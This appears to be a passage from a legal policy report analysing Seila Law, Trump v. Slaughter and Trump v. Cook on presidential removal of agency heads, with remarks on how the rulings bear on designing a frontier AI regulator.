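Seila Law LLC was a California law firm that offered debt-related legal services. In 2017 the Bureau suspected it of breaking the law in how it sold debt relief and sent it a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena, for information and documents. The firm asked the Bureau to withdraw the demand, arguing that the Director's protection from removal by the President was unconstitutional. The Bureau declined to consider that argument and told the firm to comply.

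When the firm still refused, the Bureau asked a federal district court to enforce the demand. The firm repeated its objection and lost, both there and in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court acknowledged that the Bureau had far more executive power than the FTC had in 1935, and one head instead of five, but considered itself bound by *Humphrey's* and *Morrison*. The full appeals court in Washington, D.C. had upheld the Bureau's structure in a separate case in 2018.

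In *Seila Law*, a law firm challenged the Director's protection from removal, although no President had tried to fire the Director. The Supreme Court held that a company facing an official's demand may question whether that official lawfully holds power, without proving that an official whom the President could fire at will would have acted differently. Any company that a protected regulator investigates therefore has a reason to challenge the regulator's structure, and a large one can afford to take the case to the Supreme Court.

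By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and the Bureau's own Director, Kathleen Kraninger, agreed with the firm that the Director's protection from removal was unconstitutional. The Court therefore had to appoint a private lawyer, Paul Clement, to defend the lower court's judgment. The House of Representatives also argued for the Bureau's structure.

### The majority's case against a single director

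The Court decided the case on 29 June 2020, six years before *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote for a five-justice majority with Thomas, Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh. Kagan dissented on the constitutional question with Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor. The Court struck down only the for-cause clause, so the Bureau kept operating under a Director whom the President could fire at will.

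Roberts first asked whether either exception from the earlier cases covered the Bureau. He described the *Humphrey's* exception as applying to "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power". The exception from *Morrison* and an older case covered inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration, so it did not apply to the Director, who was a principal officer.

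Roberts thought *Humphrey's* did not cover the Director either, because a single person is not a body of experts drawn from both parties. Staggered terms had also let the FTC keep experienced members, whereas the Bureau's whole leadership changed whenever its Director did. The Director's powers went well beyond those Sutherland had described in 1935. She could write binding rules under 19 statutes, decide cases inside the agency and sue companies for penalties of up to $1 million a day, before adjusting for inflation.

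That left the question of whether to create a new exception, and Roberts gave two main reasons for refusing. One was the lack of precedent. The Bureau's defenders had found only four other offices in which Congress protected a principal officer who held power alone:

- The Comptroller of the Currency had protection for one year during the Civil War.
- The Office of Special Counsel, with a single head since 1978, enforces rules on federal employers and employees.
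- The Social Security Administration, with a single head since 1994, mostly decides claims for benefits.
- The Federal Housing Finance Agency, created in 2008, mainly oversees government-sponsored mortgage companies.

Roberts dismissed the first as a wartime aberration. The others were recent. Presidents or courts had questioned each of them, and none regulated private businesses as the Bureau did.

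His other reason was the Constitution's general structure. He argued that the framers had divided power almost everywhere except in the presidency, and had made the President answer to voters for it. The Director could issue rules, start cases and set penalties without persuading any colleagues, and neither voters nor the President could remove her over a policy. The Director's term weakened the President's control further, since a President elected in 2020 would probably have had to wait until 2023 to choose a Director, and one elected in 2028 might never have chosen one.

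Roberts also criticised the Bureau's funding. Because the Director did not depend on yearly appropriations, a President could not influence the Bureau by proposing its budget or vetoing a spending bill. Roberts treated the funding as an aggravating factor and said that the Director's protection from removal was enough on its own to make the structure unconstitutional. *Seila Law* therefore did not hold that independent funding was unlawful, though later challengers could quote its criticism.

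Kagan replied that other financial regulators had similar funding, and that it mostly weakens Congress and so, if anything, helps the President.

Clement had proposed that the Court avoid striking anything down by reading the three stated causes loosely enough to let the President fire a Director over broad policy disagreements. Roberts refused, partly because nearly identical words protected the members of some two dozen commissions and partly because Congress had called the Bureau "independent". He added that *Humphrey's* had implicitly rejected firing over policy. Drafters therefore could not expect the Court to uphold a director's removal protection by interpreting it more weakly.

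### Kagan's reply

Kagan argued mainly that Congress and the President should decide how to organise agencies, because they understand the work better than judges do. Congress had protected financial regulators from political pressure for much of American history. In 1816, for example, it created the Second Bank of the United States with 25 directors, of whom the President could appoint and remove only five. She also noted that the Bureau had taken most of its powers from existing agencies whose heads were protected, including the FTC.

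Justice Kagan did not object to the Bureau's structure being new, since every form of agency had been new once. She also thought the earlier agencies with single directors were more significant than Roberts claimed. The Social Security Administration, for example, decides the claims of 64 million beneficiaries, and she doubted that its failures would lose a President fewer votes than the Bureau's would.

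Her most persuasive argument was that an agency with a single director is less likely to escape the President's control than one led by a group, because one person is easier to supervise and it is easier to know whom to blame. A Senate committee had concluded in 1977 that having several members was "a buffer against Presidential control", and she suggested that Congress had often chosen commissions for that reason.

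Roberts's point about concentrated power distinguishes a director from a commission, because commissioners have to persuade each other before they act, but it is not a reason to give the President less authority over the commissioners. If Article II requires him to control whoever executes the law, protecting five officials from removal is at least as great a problem as protecting one.

Kagan meant this as a reason to uphold the Bureau, but a justice who accepted Roberts's premise could use the same reasoning to strike down removal protection for commissions. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had rejected almost every aspect of *Humphrey's* and that he would discard the rest in a future case.

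### The advice in 2021

A careful lawyer drafting a statute for a new regulator in 2021 would have advised Congress to put a commission in charge rather than a single director. Roberts had mentioned making the Bureau a multimember agency as one possible response. The safest model was the FTC's original design, which *Humphrey's* had approved. For a frontier AI regulator, a commission would have been slower to decide whether to stop a training run.

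In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice Roberts limited the surviving exception to commissions without "substantial executive power". A commission that could halt a company's work and seek large penalties would have considerable executive power, so it might not qualify. On a literal reading, even the modern FTC did not. But the Court left *Humphrey's* in force, and lower courts continued to follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. still considered itself bound in 2025 to protect FTC commissioners from removal.

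*Slaughter* has since overruled *Humphrey's*, so drafters who follow the advice to use a commission can no longer rely on it to protect the members from dismissal. A commission may still be harder for a President to steer than a single director, for the reasons Kagan gave.

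## What did Trump v. Slaughter decide?

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held, six to three, that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reasoning affects many more officials than the FTC's five commissioners, because Congress has given for-cause protection to the heads of more than two dozen agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

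### The dismissals of March 2025

On 18 March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, by email. He told them that their continued service was "inconsistent with my Administration's priorities" and that he was acting under Article II of the Constitution. He did not cite any of the three causes for removal listed in the FTC Act. Trump had first nominated Slaughter in 2018. Her latest term ran until September 2029 and Bedoya's until September 2026.

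In the same message Trump argued that *Humphrey's* did not fit the modern FTC because the commission now had substantial executive power. He quoted a passage from *Seila Law* to argue that such an agency had no basis in history. The two commissioners sued on 27 March. In their complaint, which the Supreme Court (2025) published with the other case papers, they pointed out that the passage described an agency with a single director.

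Trump did not need the dismissals to gain a majority. Lina Khan's resignation had left two Democrats and two Republicans, and he had already nominated a third Republican, Mark Meador, whose confirmation would have given Republicans a three-to-two majority. The dismissals removed the minority members, who could not have blocked a decision but could have published their objections to it.

The day before, Andrew Ferguson, the chair Trump had chosen, had said on a podcast that if an agency exceeded the law or abused the companies it regulated, it helped to have members of the other party pointing this out in dissents. He had written more than 400 pages of dissents while in the minority.

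### From the district court to the Supreme Court

A federal district court ruled for Slaughter on 17 July 2025 and barred officials from interfering with her work. Bedoya had resigned in June, so the court dismissed his claims. On 2 September a divided appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the order, as the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court reinstates Biden FTC commissioner fired by Trump* reported. The appeals court thought the government had no real chance of winning, because the Supreme Court had unanimously decided the same question about the same agency ninety years earlier.

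By then, however, the Supreme Court had shown that it might not follow *Humphrey's*. Early in 2025 Trump had fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes over unions and unfair treatment of workers. A district court reinstated her. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court granted a stay, which suspended that ruling while the appeal continued. The Court said the government was likely to show that the board had "considerable executive power", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Justice Kagan dissented, accusing the majority of using emergency orders to revise existing law.

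In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Court also let the President keep dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission out of office while their case continued. It did the same with a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about being fired or disciplined.

These orders suggested that the Supreme Court would soon overrule *Humphrey's*, but lower courts had to follow it until then, because only the Supreme Court may overrule its own precedents. The appeals court in Slaughter's case confined *Wilcox* to the NLRB and applied *Humphrey's* to the FTC, the agency that case had concerned. Later in September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended Slaughter's reinstatement as well, and took over the case before the appeals court had given a final ruling. It heard argument on 8 December 2025 and decided the case on 29 June 2026.

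Slaughter was out of office for those nine months, so the FTC would have made decisions without her even if she had won. A commissioner's legal protection is therefore much weaker if courts will not enforce it while deciding whether it is valid.

### The majority's argument

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion. Justices Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined all of it, and Justice Thomas joined all but a short part listing questions the Court had left open.

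Roberts began with Article II, which vests the executive power in one President, a choice he argued the framers made deliberately. After independence, most states had weak governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 wanted a similar national executive. One of them, Edmund Randolph, called a single executive "the foetus of monarchy". The convention rejected his view, partly because members of a group can shift responsibility onto one another. Alexander Hamilton argued during the ratification debate that the public often cannot tell whom to blame when several people share executive power.

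One person cannot carry out every law, so the President needs officers. Hamilton called them his "assistants or deputies", subject to his supervision. Roberts inferred from this that the President must be able to fire them at will. If an officer could use executive power against the President's wishes and keep the job, the President would in effect be sharing his power, as the governors had shared theirs with their councils.

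Most of the constitutional argument depends on this inference, because the Constitution gives the President no express power of removal. Someone could accept that there is only one President and still think he has enough control over a commissioner he can dismiss for neglect of duty. Roberts needed historical evidence that the founding generation had drawn the stricter conclusion.

He relied mainly on the Decision of 1789 and on *Myers*. He added that the Presidents from Washington to Jackson had believed they held the removal power, and that the Supreme Court had described the matter as settled in 1839 and 1897.

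None of this directly showed that Congress could not limit the President's reasons for dismissal. Roberts argued, however, that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict the President's power to grant pardons or veto bills. On this view, when Congress recognised the source of the removal power in 1789, it also recognised that it could not regulate that power.

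That left *Humphrey's*. Roberts read the decision as covering only agencies with "no part of the executive power", and said that this much of it might survive. He then wrote: "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." Before overruling a precedent, the Court considers *stare decisis*, the principle that courts should normally stand by their earlier decisions. Roberts found that every factor it usually weighs counted against *Humphrey's*:

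- **Reasoning.** The 1935 Court could describe investigating and prosecuting companies as something other than executive work only by giving it a new name.
- **Consistency.** Later cases had rejected the premises of *Humphrey's*, and the Court had applied it only once, in *Wiener*, in 1958.
- **Workability.** Judges and lawyers disagreed over whether it protected all multimember agencies, only those with a partisan balance, only those with modest executive power, or only close copies of the FTC of 1935.
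- **Reliance.** Congress had relied on the decision, but in doing so it had taken control that belonged to the President.

The Court then turned to what the FTC does. It enforces about eighty statutes, and Roberts identified three of its powers as executive.

The FTC makes binding rules. Congress has told it, for example, to decide which business practices are "unfair or deceptive", what papers a company must file before buying another, and how websites must get parents' consent before collecting data about children. The statutes leave it wide discretion over all three.

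The FTC also decides cases itself. After investigating a business, it can rule that the business has broken the law and order it to stop before any court has considered the case. Disobeying the order sometimes brings financial penalties.

Finally, it sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. It chooses whom to sue and whether to seek an injunction, customer refunds or a civil penalty. In 2025 a case it brought against Amazon ended in a $2.5 billion judgment.

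Roberts called this "not a close case". He did not say whether an agency needs all three powers before the President must be able to fire its heads, but any one of them seems to be enough under his more general statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The President could therefore probably still fire the heads of a frontier AI regulator that could forbid a training run but had to leave every lawsuit to the Department of Justice.

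The government also argued that courts have no power to reinstate a dismissed officer. The Court did not need to decide that issue because it found Slaughter's dismissal lawful. The government may raise the argument again if a President fires an officer whom Congress can still protect from removal.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the Constitution leaves Congress and the President to decide together how much independence a commission should have, and that they had been doing so since at least 1887.

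Sotomayor thought it circular to find a removal power in the words "the executive Power", because the dispute is about what those words include. She added that the clause requiring the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed imposes a duty to follow the law, so it would be odd to read it as giving him a power to ignore a statute.

She also argued that the framers were unlikely to have given the President more power over officials than the English king had. Parliament had often limited the Crown's ability to dismiss officers. Even Bamzai and Prakash, whose article Roberts quoted in support, accept that Parliament could override the usual rule that officers served at the Crown's pleasure. Roberts did not answer this point directly.

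Sotomayor quoted Hamilton's statement in the *Federalist*, a series of essays supporting ratification, that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts replied that "displace" might have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton regarded removal as part of the President's executive power. The quotation cannot establish current law, since both sides agree that the Senate has no such veto, but it suggests that Hamilton, one of the strongest advocates of a single President, did not at first think the President had to be able to fire everyone under him.

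Sotomayor took the same view of the Decision of 1789 as Kagan had in *Seila Law*. Roberts answered that whether the President held the removal power and whether Congress could limit it were "one and the same."

She also argued that the First Congress created bodies that the President did not fully control. Her best example was the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. Its five members were three cabinet secretaries, the Vice President and the Chief Justice, and the President could not fire the Vice President or the Chief Justice from their main offices. Roberts replied that the President could still have removed them from the commission, though Sotomayor found no evidence that any President had tried. The President could fire a majority of the members at will, so the example is weak support for a commission whose members are all protected from removal.

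Her evidence after 1887 is much stronger. Congress had protected the heads of dozens of agencies like the FTC from removal, and more than a dozen Presidents had accepted this with hardly any objection. Roberts responded by citing *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress, or sometimes one chamber alone, cancel an executive decision without passing a law. Congress had written nearly 300 of these vetoes into statutes over fifty years, and the Court had treated how common they were as a reason to examine them more closely.

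The comparison with *Chadha* helps Roberts less than he suggests. As Sotomayor pointed out, the Constitution sets out in detail how Congress must pass a law, and the legislative veto violated those requirements. The Constitution has no comparable requirements for firing commissioners. *Chadha* shows that long practice cannot override clear text, but the dispute in *Slaughter* arose because the text was unclear.

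**Reliance.** Sotomayor gave examples of Congress relying on the Court's rulings. Within weeks of *Humphrey's*, for instance, the House amended the bill creating the NLRB to give its members the kind of removal protection the Court had just approved. She also explained that other safeguards for commissions depend on removal protection. Without it, a President can get around a partisan-balance requirement by firing every member from the other party, as Trump had done at the FTC, and can cut short a seven-year term whenever he likes.

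Roberts replied that Congress has no legitimate interest in keeping power that the Constitution gives to someone else. He added that agencies insulated from the President tend to become more dependent on Congress, citing a 2001 article Kagan wrote as a law professor. He said in a footnote that Congress's wish for independence might matter when a court decides whether the rest of a statute can stand without the removal clause.

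Sotomayor's argument was the stronger one in this exchange. *Stare decisis* is meant to protect people who have relied on a decision that may have been wrong, so saying that the decision was wrong does not answer her. Roberts's case for overruling *Humphrey's* is more convincing where he criticises its reasoning, which hardly anyone still defended. Neither Slaughter nor the dissenters claimed that the modern FTC lacked executive power. The dissenters defended the result of *Humphrey's* with the *Morrison* test that Kagan had used in *Seila Law*.

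**Workability.** The majority cited five competing readings of *Humphrey's* as proof that nobody knew how to apply it. Sotomayor replied that Congress had followed much the same model for over a century, that the Supreme Court had needed to return to multimember commissions only once, and that the recent confusion came from the Court's own emergency orders. The majority's examples largely support her. Three came from judicial opinions written in 2025 and one from Slaughter's brief. The fifth came from a 2024 dissent that predates those orders, so the orders cannot explain all of the disagreement.

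She thought the new rule would cause more trouble. The majority suggested that the rule might not apply to bodies such as the Tax Court, and the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors on the same day, but she found no clear principle behind the exceptions.

Roberts asked where the dissenters' approach would stop. At argument, Slaughter had accepted that the President must be able to fire purely executive officers, that *Seila Law* was right and that he has removal power by default. Her remaining argument was that courts should uphold any reasonable limit Congress chose. On that view, Roberts wrote, Congress could take the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Education and most of the Department of Justice out of the President's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing of the kind in the ninety years *Humphrey's* had been law, and that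 courts could step in if it ever stopped a President from doing his constitutional work. The majority was unwilling to rely, as she did, on Congress's restraint and judges' sense of what is reasonable.

### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority opinion but wrote separately about the powers the ruling gives the President. In his view, Congress has given independent agencies legislative power by letting them write binding rules under vague instructions, and judicial power by letting them decide disputes in-house. A President who controls the commissioners can now use both powers. This description is in tension with the majority opinion, which classed the same activities as executive.

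Gorsuch traced the arrangement to early twentieth-century thinkers such as Woodrow Wilson and James Landis, who wanted experts to run new agencies that were protected from politics and combined powers the Constitution keeps apart. Before *Humphrey's*, Congress had a reason to hesitate to give agencies power, because the President might in practice control how they used it. The 1935 decision removed that worry, and Gorsuch thought it had encouraged Congress to delegate more.

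He answered "Maybe" to the question of whether Congress would have delegated as much power without removal protection, because it had also given sweeping powers to ordinary executive agencies whose heads the President could always fire. But he thought Congress "very possibly" would not have delegated as much.

He was especially concerned about what a President could do with many commissions at once. A company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, then face an FTC rule against one of its established practices, a workplace-safety case and a prosecution for an offence that the Securities and Exchange Commission had newly defined. No one person could direct all of these when the commissions' members were protected from removal.

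Congress would find it hard to take the power back. It can delegate authority by a simple majority if the President signs the bill, but a President who wants to keep that authority can veto a later bill to withdraw it. Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Gorsuch called this a ratchet, and Sotomayor raised the same difficulty. Congress can still use its control of spending to influence what an agency does.

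Gorsuch therefore wanted the courts to police delegation, and he listed several doctrines they could use. The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its power to make laws, though the Court has often been reluctant to enforce it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear permission in a statute. Courts can also strike down vague prohibitions and require a judge and jury in cases that agencies now decide themselves.

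No other justice joined the concurrence, so it is weak evidence of what the Court will do. Still, Congress would take a risk by giving a frontier AI regulator a general instruction to prevent dangerous systems, because a developer could argue that Congress had never clearly authorised the agency to stop a training run. A statute that defined the covered systems and the grounds for an order would be easier to defend, and would also leave less discretion to a President who controlled the agency.

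### What it means for other commissions

The Court ruled only on the FTC. *Slaughter* did not formally strike down the removal clauses in other commissions' statutes, though many are identical to the FTC's. Members of those commissions have to infer from the Court's reasoning whether they are still protected. The Congressional Research Service concluded that clauses protecting commissioners who have executive power are on "precarious legal footing", and that the President can now likely remove these officials at will.

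The inference is easy for some commissions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission makes binding safety rules and enforces them against companies, much as the FTC does in its own field. In *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired*, the law firm Keller and Heckman expected the courts to uphold the dismissals there.

The NLRB is a slightly harder question because it mostly decides individual cases and runs union elections. The majority had left open the status of courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, and the National Law Review's *What the Supreme Court’s Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* (2026) suggested that Wilcox might compare the board to them. The article still predicted that she would very probably lose, since the board investigates private employers and enforces the law against them. As of 2 July 2026, she had not asked the Supreme Court to hear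 her case.

Some of the agencies Sotomayor listed as at risk are much less like the FTC. The Chemical Safety Board, for example, investigates chemical disasters, and the majority noted that purely investigative powers may not be executive. The government could still argue that an investigator who can demand documents from a company is carrying out a congressional mandate against that company.

The ruling's first application came within a day, on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. This left in place an earlier decision by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which had upheld her dismissal. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits and does not bind other courts. But the appeals court's decision already covers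 an agency whose main work is judging disputes between the government and its own employees, not regulating private parties.

Before *Slaughter* was decided, members of at least eight agencies had sued over their dismissals. According to Mondaq's *The End Of Humphrey's Executor*, they included former members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, and the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which handles labour disputes within the government. Plaintiffs whose agencies regulate private businesses can no longer rely on *Humphrey's*. To win, they would have to persuade a court that their agency falls outside the executive power or within one of the exceptions the majority left open.

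## Which officials can Congress still protect from removal?

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court held five to four that Congress may protect governors of the Federal Reserve from being fired at will. The decision stopped President Trump from removing a governor, and came on the same day that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the governors as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. The Court left open whether Congress may protect the judges of some specialised courts and officials who only gather information for Congress. Older decisions let Congress protect some inferior officers, though *Slaughter* has made those decisions less secure.

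### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members, who serve staggered 14-year terms. The President may remove them only "for cause", a phrase the Federal Reserve Act does not define. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022, and the Senate later confirmed her for a full term that runs until 2038.

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence to get better loan terms. According to Justice Thomas's dissent, she took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and, 14 days later, a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia, and promised in each agreement to live in that property for the next year.

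Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote on social media that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a letter removing her from office for "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct". No President had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

Cook sued, and on 9 September a federal district court ordered the board to keep her in office while the case continued. The court thought that only conduct in office could count as cause, and that she should have had a hearing before being removed. The appeals court refused to suspend the order, so the government asked the Supreme Court to do it. The government argued that Trump had cause to fire Cook, and did not argue that the Constitution gave him the power to fire governors at will.

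### What "for cause" requires

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, which Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined. Roberts thought that accepting any of the government's three arguments for suspending the order would turn the governors' protection into at-will employment.

The government first argued that courts may not review the President's decision that cause exists. Roberts agreed that, short of impeachment, only the President can decide to remove a governor, but said a court must still interpret the statute to determine whether he has complied with it. Congress could have excluded judicial review but had not. Courts had also long reviewed the grounds for dismissing officials, in a line of cases that began with an English decision in 1615.

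The two sides disagreed about what "cause" means. The government thought it covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook thought it covered only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the office. Roberts rejected both definitions and set a "substantial threshold" without defining it fully. A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The main question is whether the misconduct shows that the governor is unfit for the job or gives the President an excuse to appoint someone he likes better.

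Finally, the government argued that a court may not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit and can at most award back pay later. Roberts replied that courts had traditionally protected sitting officials until another court settled who held the office. Thomas objected that the Court had never before upheld an order blocking a President's removal of an executive officer.

Under this part of the ruling, any official whose protection survives can now ask to stay at work during a lawsuit, but she must show, among other things, that her removal was probably unlawful. Cook kept voting on interest rates while her case went on, whereas Slaughter was out of office for the last nine months of hers.

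The Court rejected these arguments and decided the application on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The statute mentions neither, but Roberts relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1901 and 1903 that described notice and a hearing as essential when an official has a fixed term. Congress legislated against that background when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

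The President only has to explain the evidence to the governor, give her a way to respond and set a deadline, and he can do all of this in writing without meeting her. Trump's social media post did none of these things.

Roberts added that a term counts as fixed only if the official also has some protection from removal. Otherwise the term limits how long the official can serve but doesn't guarantee any time in office. An FTC commissioner's seven-year term therefore probably no longer carries any right to a hearing, since *Slaughter* removed the for-cause protection that went with it.

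The Court did not decide whether Trump may fire Cook. Nobody had yet established what she did, and the record did not contain the mortgage documents. Trump may try again if he follows the procedure, and the courts would then have to decide whether an alleged fraud from before she took office meets the threshold. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, said in Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* that it "remains to be seen" how a second attempt would fare. As of 6 July 2026, the Congressional Research Service expected the lower courts to say more about the meaning of cause and the procedure.

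### The argument from the early national banks

Thomas would have struck down the governors' removal protection, although the government had not asked for that. Roberts answered him in a few paragraphs, which are now the main authority for protecting any principal officer with executive power.

Roberts started with the First Bank of the United States, which the First Congress chartered in 1791. The government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton thought this was essential, because people would not trust the bank's credit if they suspected politicians were directing it for short-term ends. The Second Bank of 1816, which Kagan had cited in *Seila Law*, was similar, and stockholders chose most of its directors. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had deliberately kept monetary policy away from the President, and that the Federal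 Reserve continued the tradition.

He conceded that the Federal Reserve is much more powerful than either bank, but argued that a modern institution need only be consistent with the principles behind the early ones. He took this approach from *United States v. Rahimi*, a 2024 case about gun rights. He drew from the banks the principle that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference."

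Thomas disputed the comparison because the early banks provided banking services to the government and had no power to regulate anyone. Hamilton had argued that the First Bank was constitutional because its rules would concern only its own property, much like those of a private partnership. The Board of Governors, by contrast, regulates commercial banks, can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements and can ban individuals from the industry. Thomas also pointed out that the designers of the Federal Reserve had admired the German central bank and thought American practice was backward.

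Thomas's account of the history is more convincing. Roberts cited a historian who called the early banks a "watchdog" over state banks, but they influenced those banks through business dealings rather than binding orders. The early directors were also beyond the President's control mainly because stockholders had chosen them, whereas the President appoints every Federal Reserve governor. The Federal Reserve's privately owned regional banks resemble the early banks more closely than its board does.

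Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers relate to monetary policy and whether history might support other exceptions, but the majority did not answer her.

Justice Barrett and Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separate dissents, mainly because they thought the Court had decided too much. Alito complained that the Court had spent more than 280 days on an application it should have settled with a short order, while the lower courts waited. Barrett also thought the district court's order prevented Trump from firing Cook over the mortgages even after a proper hearing, but Roberts read it as blocking only the dismissal in the August letter.

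These three dissenters took no position on whether the governors' protection is constitutional. Five justices upheld it and one rejected it. Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that he would not leave the question open after *Slaughter* because, if people doubted the Federal Reserve's independence even temporarily, the President might try to fire several governors at once and the uncertainty could damage the economy.

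Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The other three justices who upheld Cook's protection would have upheld Slaughter's too. Unless the Court's membership or another justice's view changes, an official who wants a new exception will need to persuade both of them.

The Congressional Research Service infers from the two rulings that the Court may now look for founding-era analogues, early institutions that Congress insulated from the President to a similar degree. *Slaughter* supports this reading, because the majority left room for "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch" and noted the weight *Myers* gave to the practice of the early Congresses and Presidents.

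### Judges outside the regular judiciary

Federal judges appointed under Article III of the Constitution serve for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment. Judges serve fixed terms on the courts Congress has created outside Article III, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. The President may remove a Tax Court judge only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and an opportunity for a public hearing.

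In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left for another case whether Congress can protect these judges from removal, after the government had agreed that they raise different questions. Protection for them has better historical support than protection for regulators. Congress gave justices of the peace in the District of Columbia five-year terms, and Chief Justice John Marshall held in 1803 that the President could not remove one at will. Roberts explained in a footnote that such justices exercised the judicial power of the District, not the President's executive power. He said the same of judges in the territories.

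The Tax Court is harder to classify, because it rules on the decisions of a federal agency and has no territory of its own. The Supreme Court said in *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991) that the Tax Court exercises judicial power, but the federal appeals court in Washington placed it in the executive branch in *Kuretski v. Commissioner* (2014). Congress responded the next year with a statute declaring the Tax Court independent of that branch, but such a declaration cannot settle a constitutional question.

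Congress could not protect a regulator's own hearing officers from removal simply by calling them judges. *Slaughter* classed the FTC's in-house decisions as executive, even though they follow a hearing and resemble court judgments. Congress would have a stronger basis for protecting the judges of a separate court that only heard developers' appeals against a frontier AI regulator, but that court could not start a case or write a rule.

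### Officials who inform Congress

The Court also accepted in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. It relied on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which concerned the original Federal Election Commission. Leaders in Congress had chosen most of the commission's voting members. The Court held there that members chosen this way could not make rules or bring lawsuits, because only properly appointed officers of the United States may do so. They could still gather and publish information, since Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees.

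The *Buckley* distinction depends partly on the purpose of an investigation. A congressional committee can demand a company's documents to decide whether to change the law, and a body that collects the same documents for Congress is doing legislative work, while a regulator that collects them to decide whether to sue the company is preparing to enforce the law. *Slaughter* can be cited to support treating investigation as either legislative or executive. The majority cited *Buckley* on powers "of an investigative and informative nature", but elsewhere described investigative powers as quintessentially executive.

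A body that belongs to Congress also cannot enforce the law. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, GAO, by passing a joint resolution for one of five stated causes. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official Congress could remove this way could not decide which budget cuts the President had to make. GAO can investigate an agency and publish a damaging report, but it cannot order the agency to change.

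### The dispute over the Register of Copyrights

It can be hard to tell whether an office belongs to Congress. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress and advises Congress on copyright law. But it also registers copyrights and issues regulations that bind private parties. The President appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who runs the office.

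In May 2025 Trump fired the Librarian of Congress and then the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter. She sued, and a court order let her keep working during the case. Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)*, a tracker of emergency cases, records that on 27 October 2025 the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. The Court put off the request until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*. According to the Congressional Research Service, it then refused the request but said the refusal was not a ruling on the merits.

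The office can reasonably be seen as part of Congress, because it sits in the Library and advises legislators, or as executive, because it issues regulations. The second view also has support from a 2012 ruling in which the federal appeals court in Washington treated the Library as part of the executive branch and struck down removal protection for the judges who set copyright royalties.

*Slaughter* favours the government on this point because the majority classified the FTC by what it does. But Perlmutter could win even if the Register has executive power. The Librarian appoints the Register, so the authority to fire her may belong to the Librarian, not the President. The government would then have to show that someone had lawfully taken over the Librarian's job.

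An office that advised Congress on AI and also issued a few binding technical rules would invite the same dispute, so designers of an AI body have reason to keep those functions separate.

### Why inferior officers are less secure than before

Congress has more freedom to protect inferior officers from removal than to protect the heads of agencies. This principle goes back to *United States v. Perkins* (1886), in which the Supreme Court ruled for a cadet engineer whom the Navy had discharged because it did not need him. A statute allowed dismissal in peacetime only after a court-martial. The Court reasoned that if Congress lets the head of a department appoint an inferior officer, it may also limit the head's power to remove that officer.

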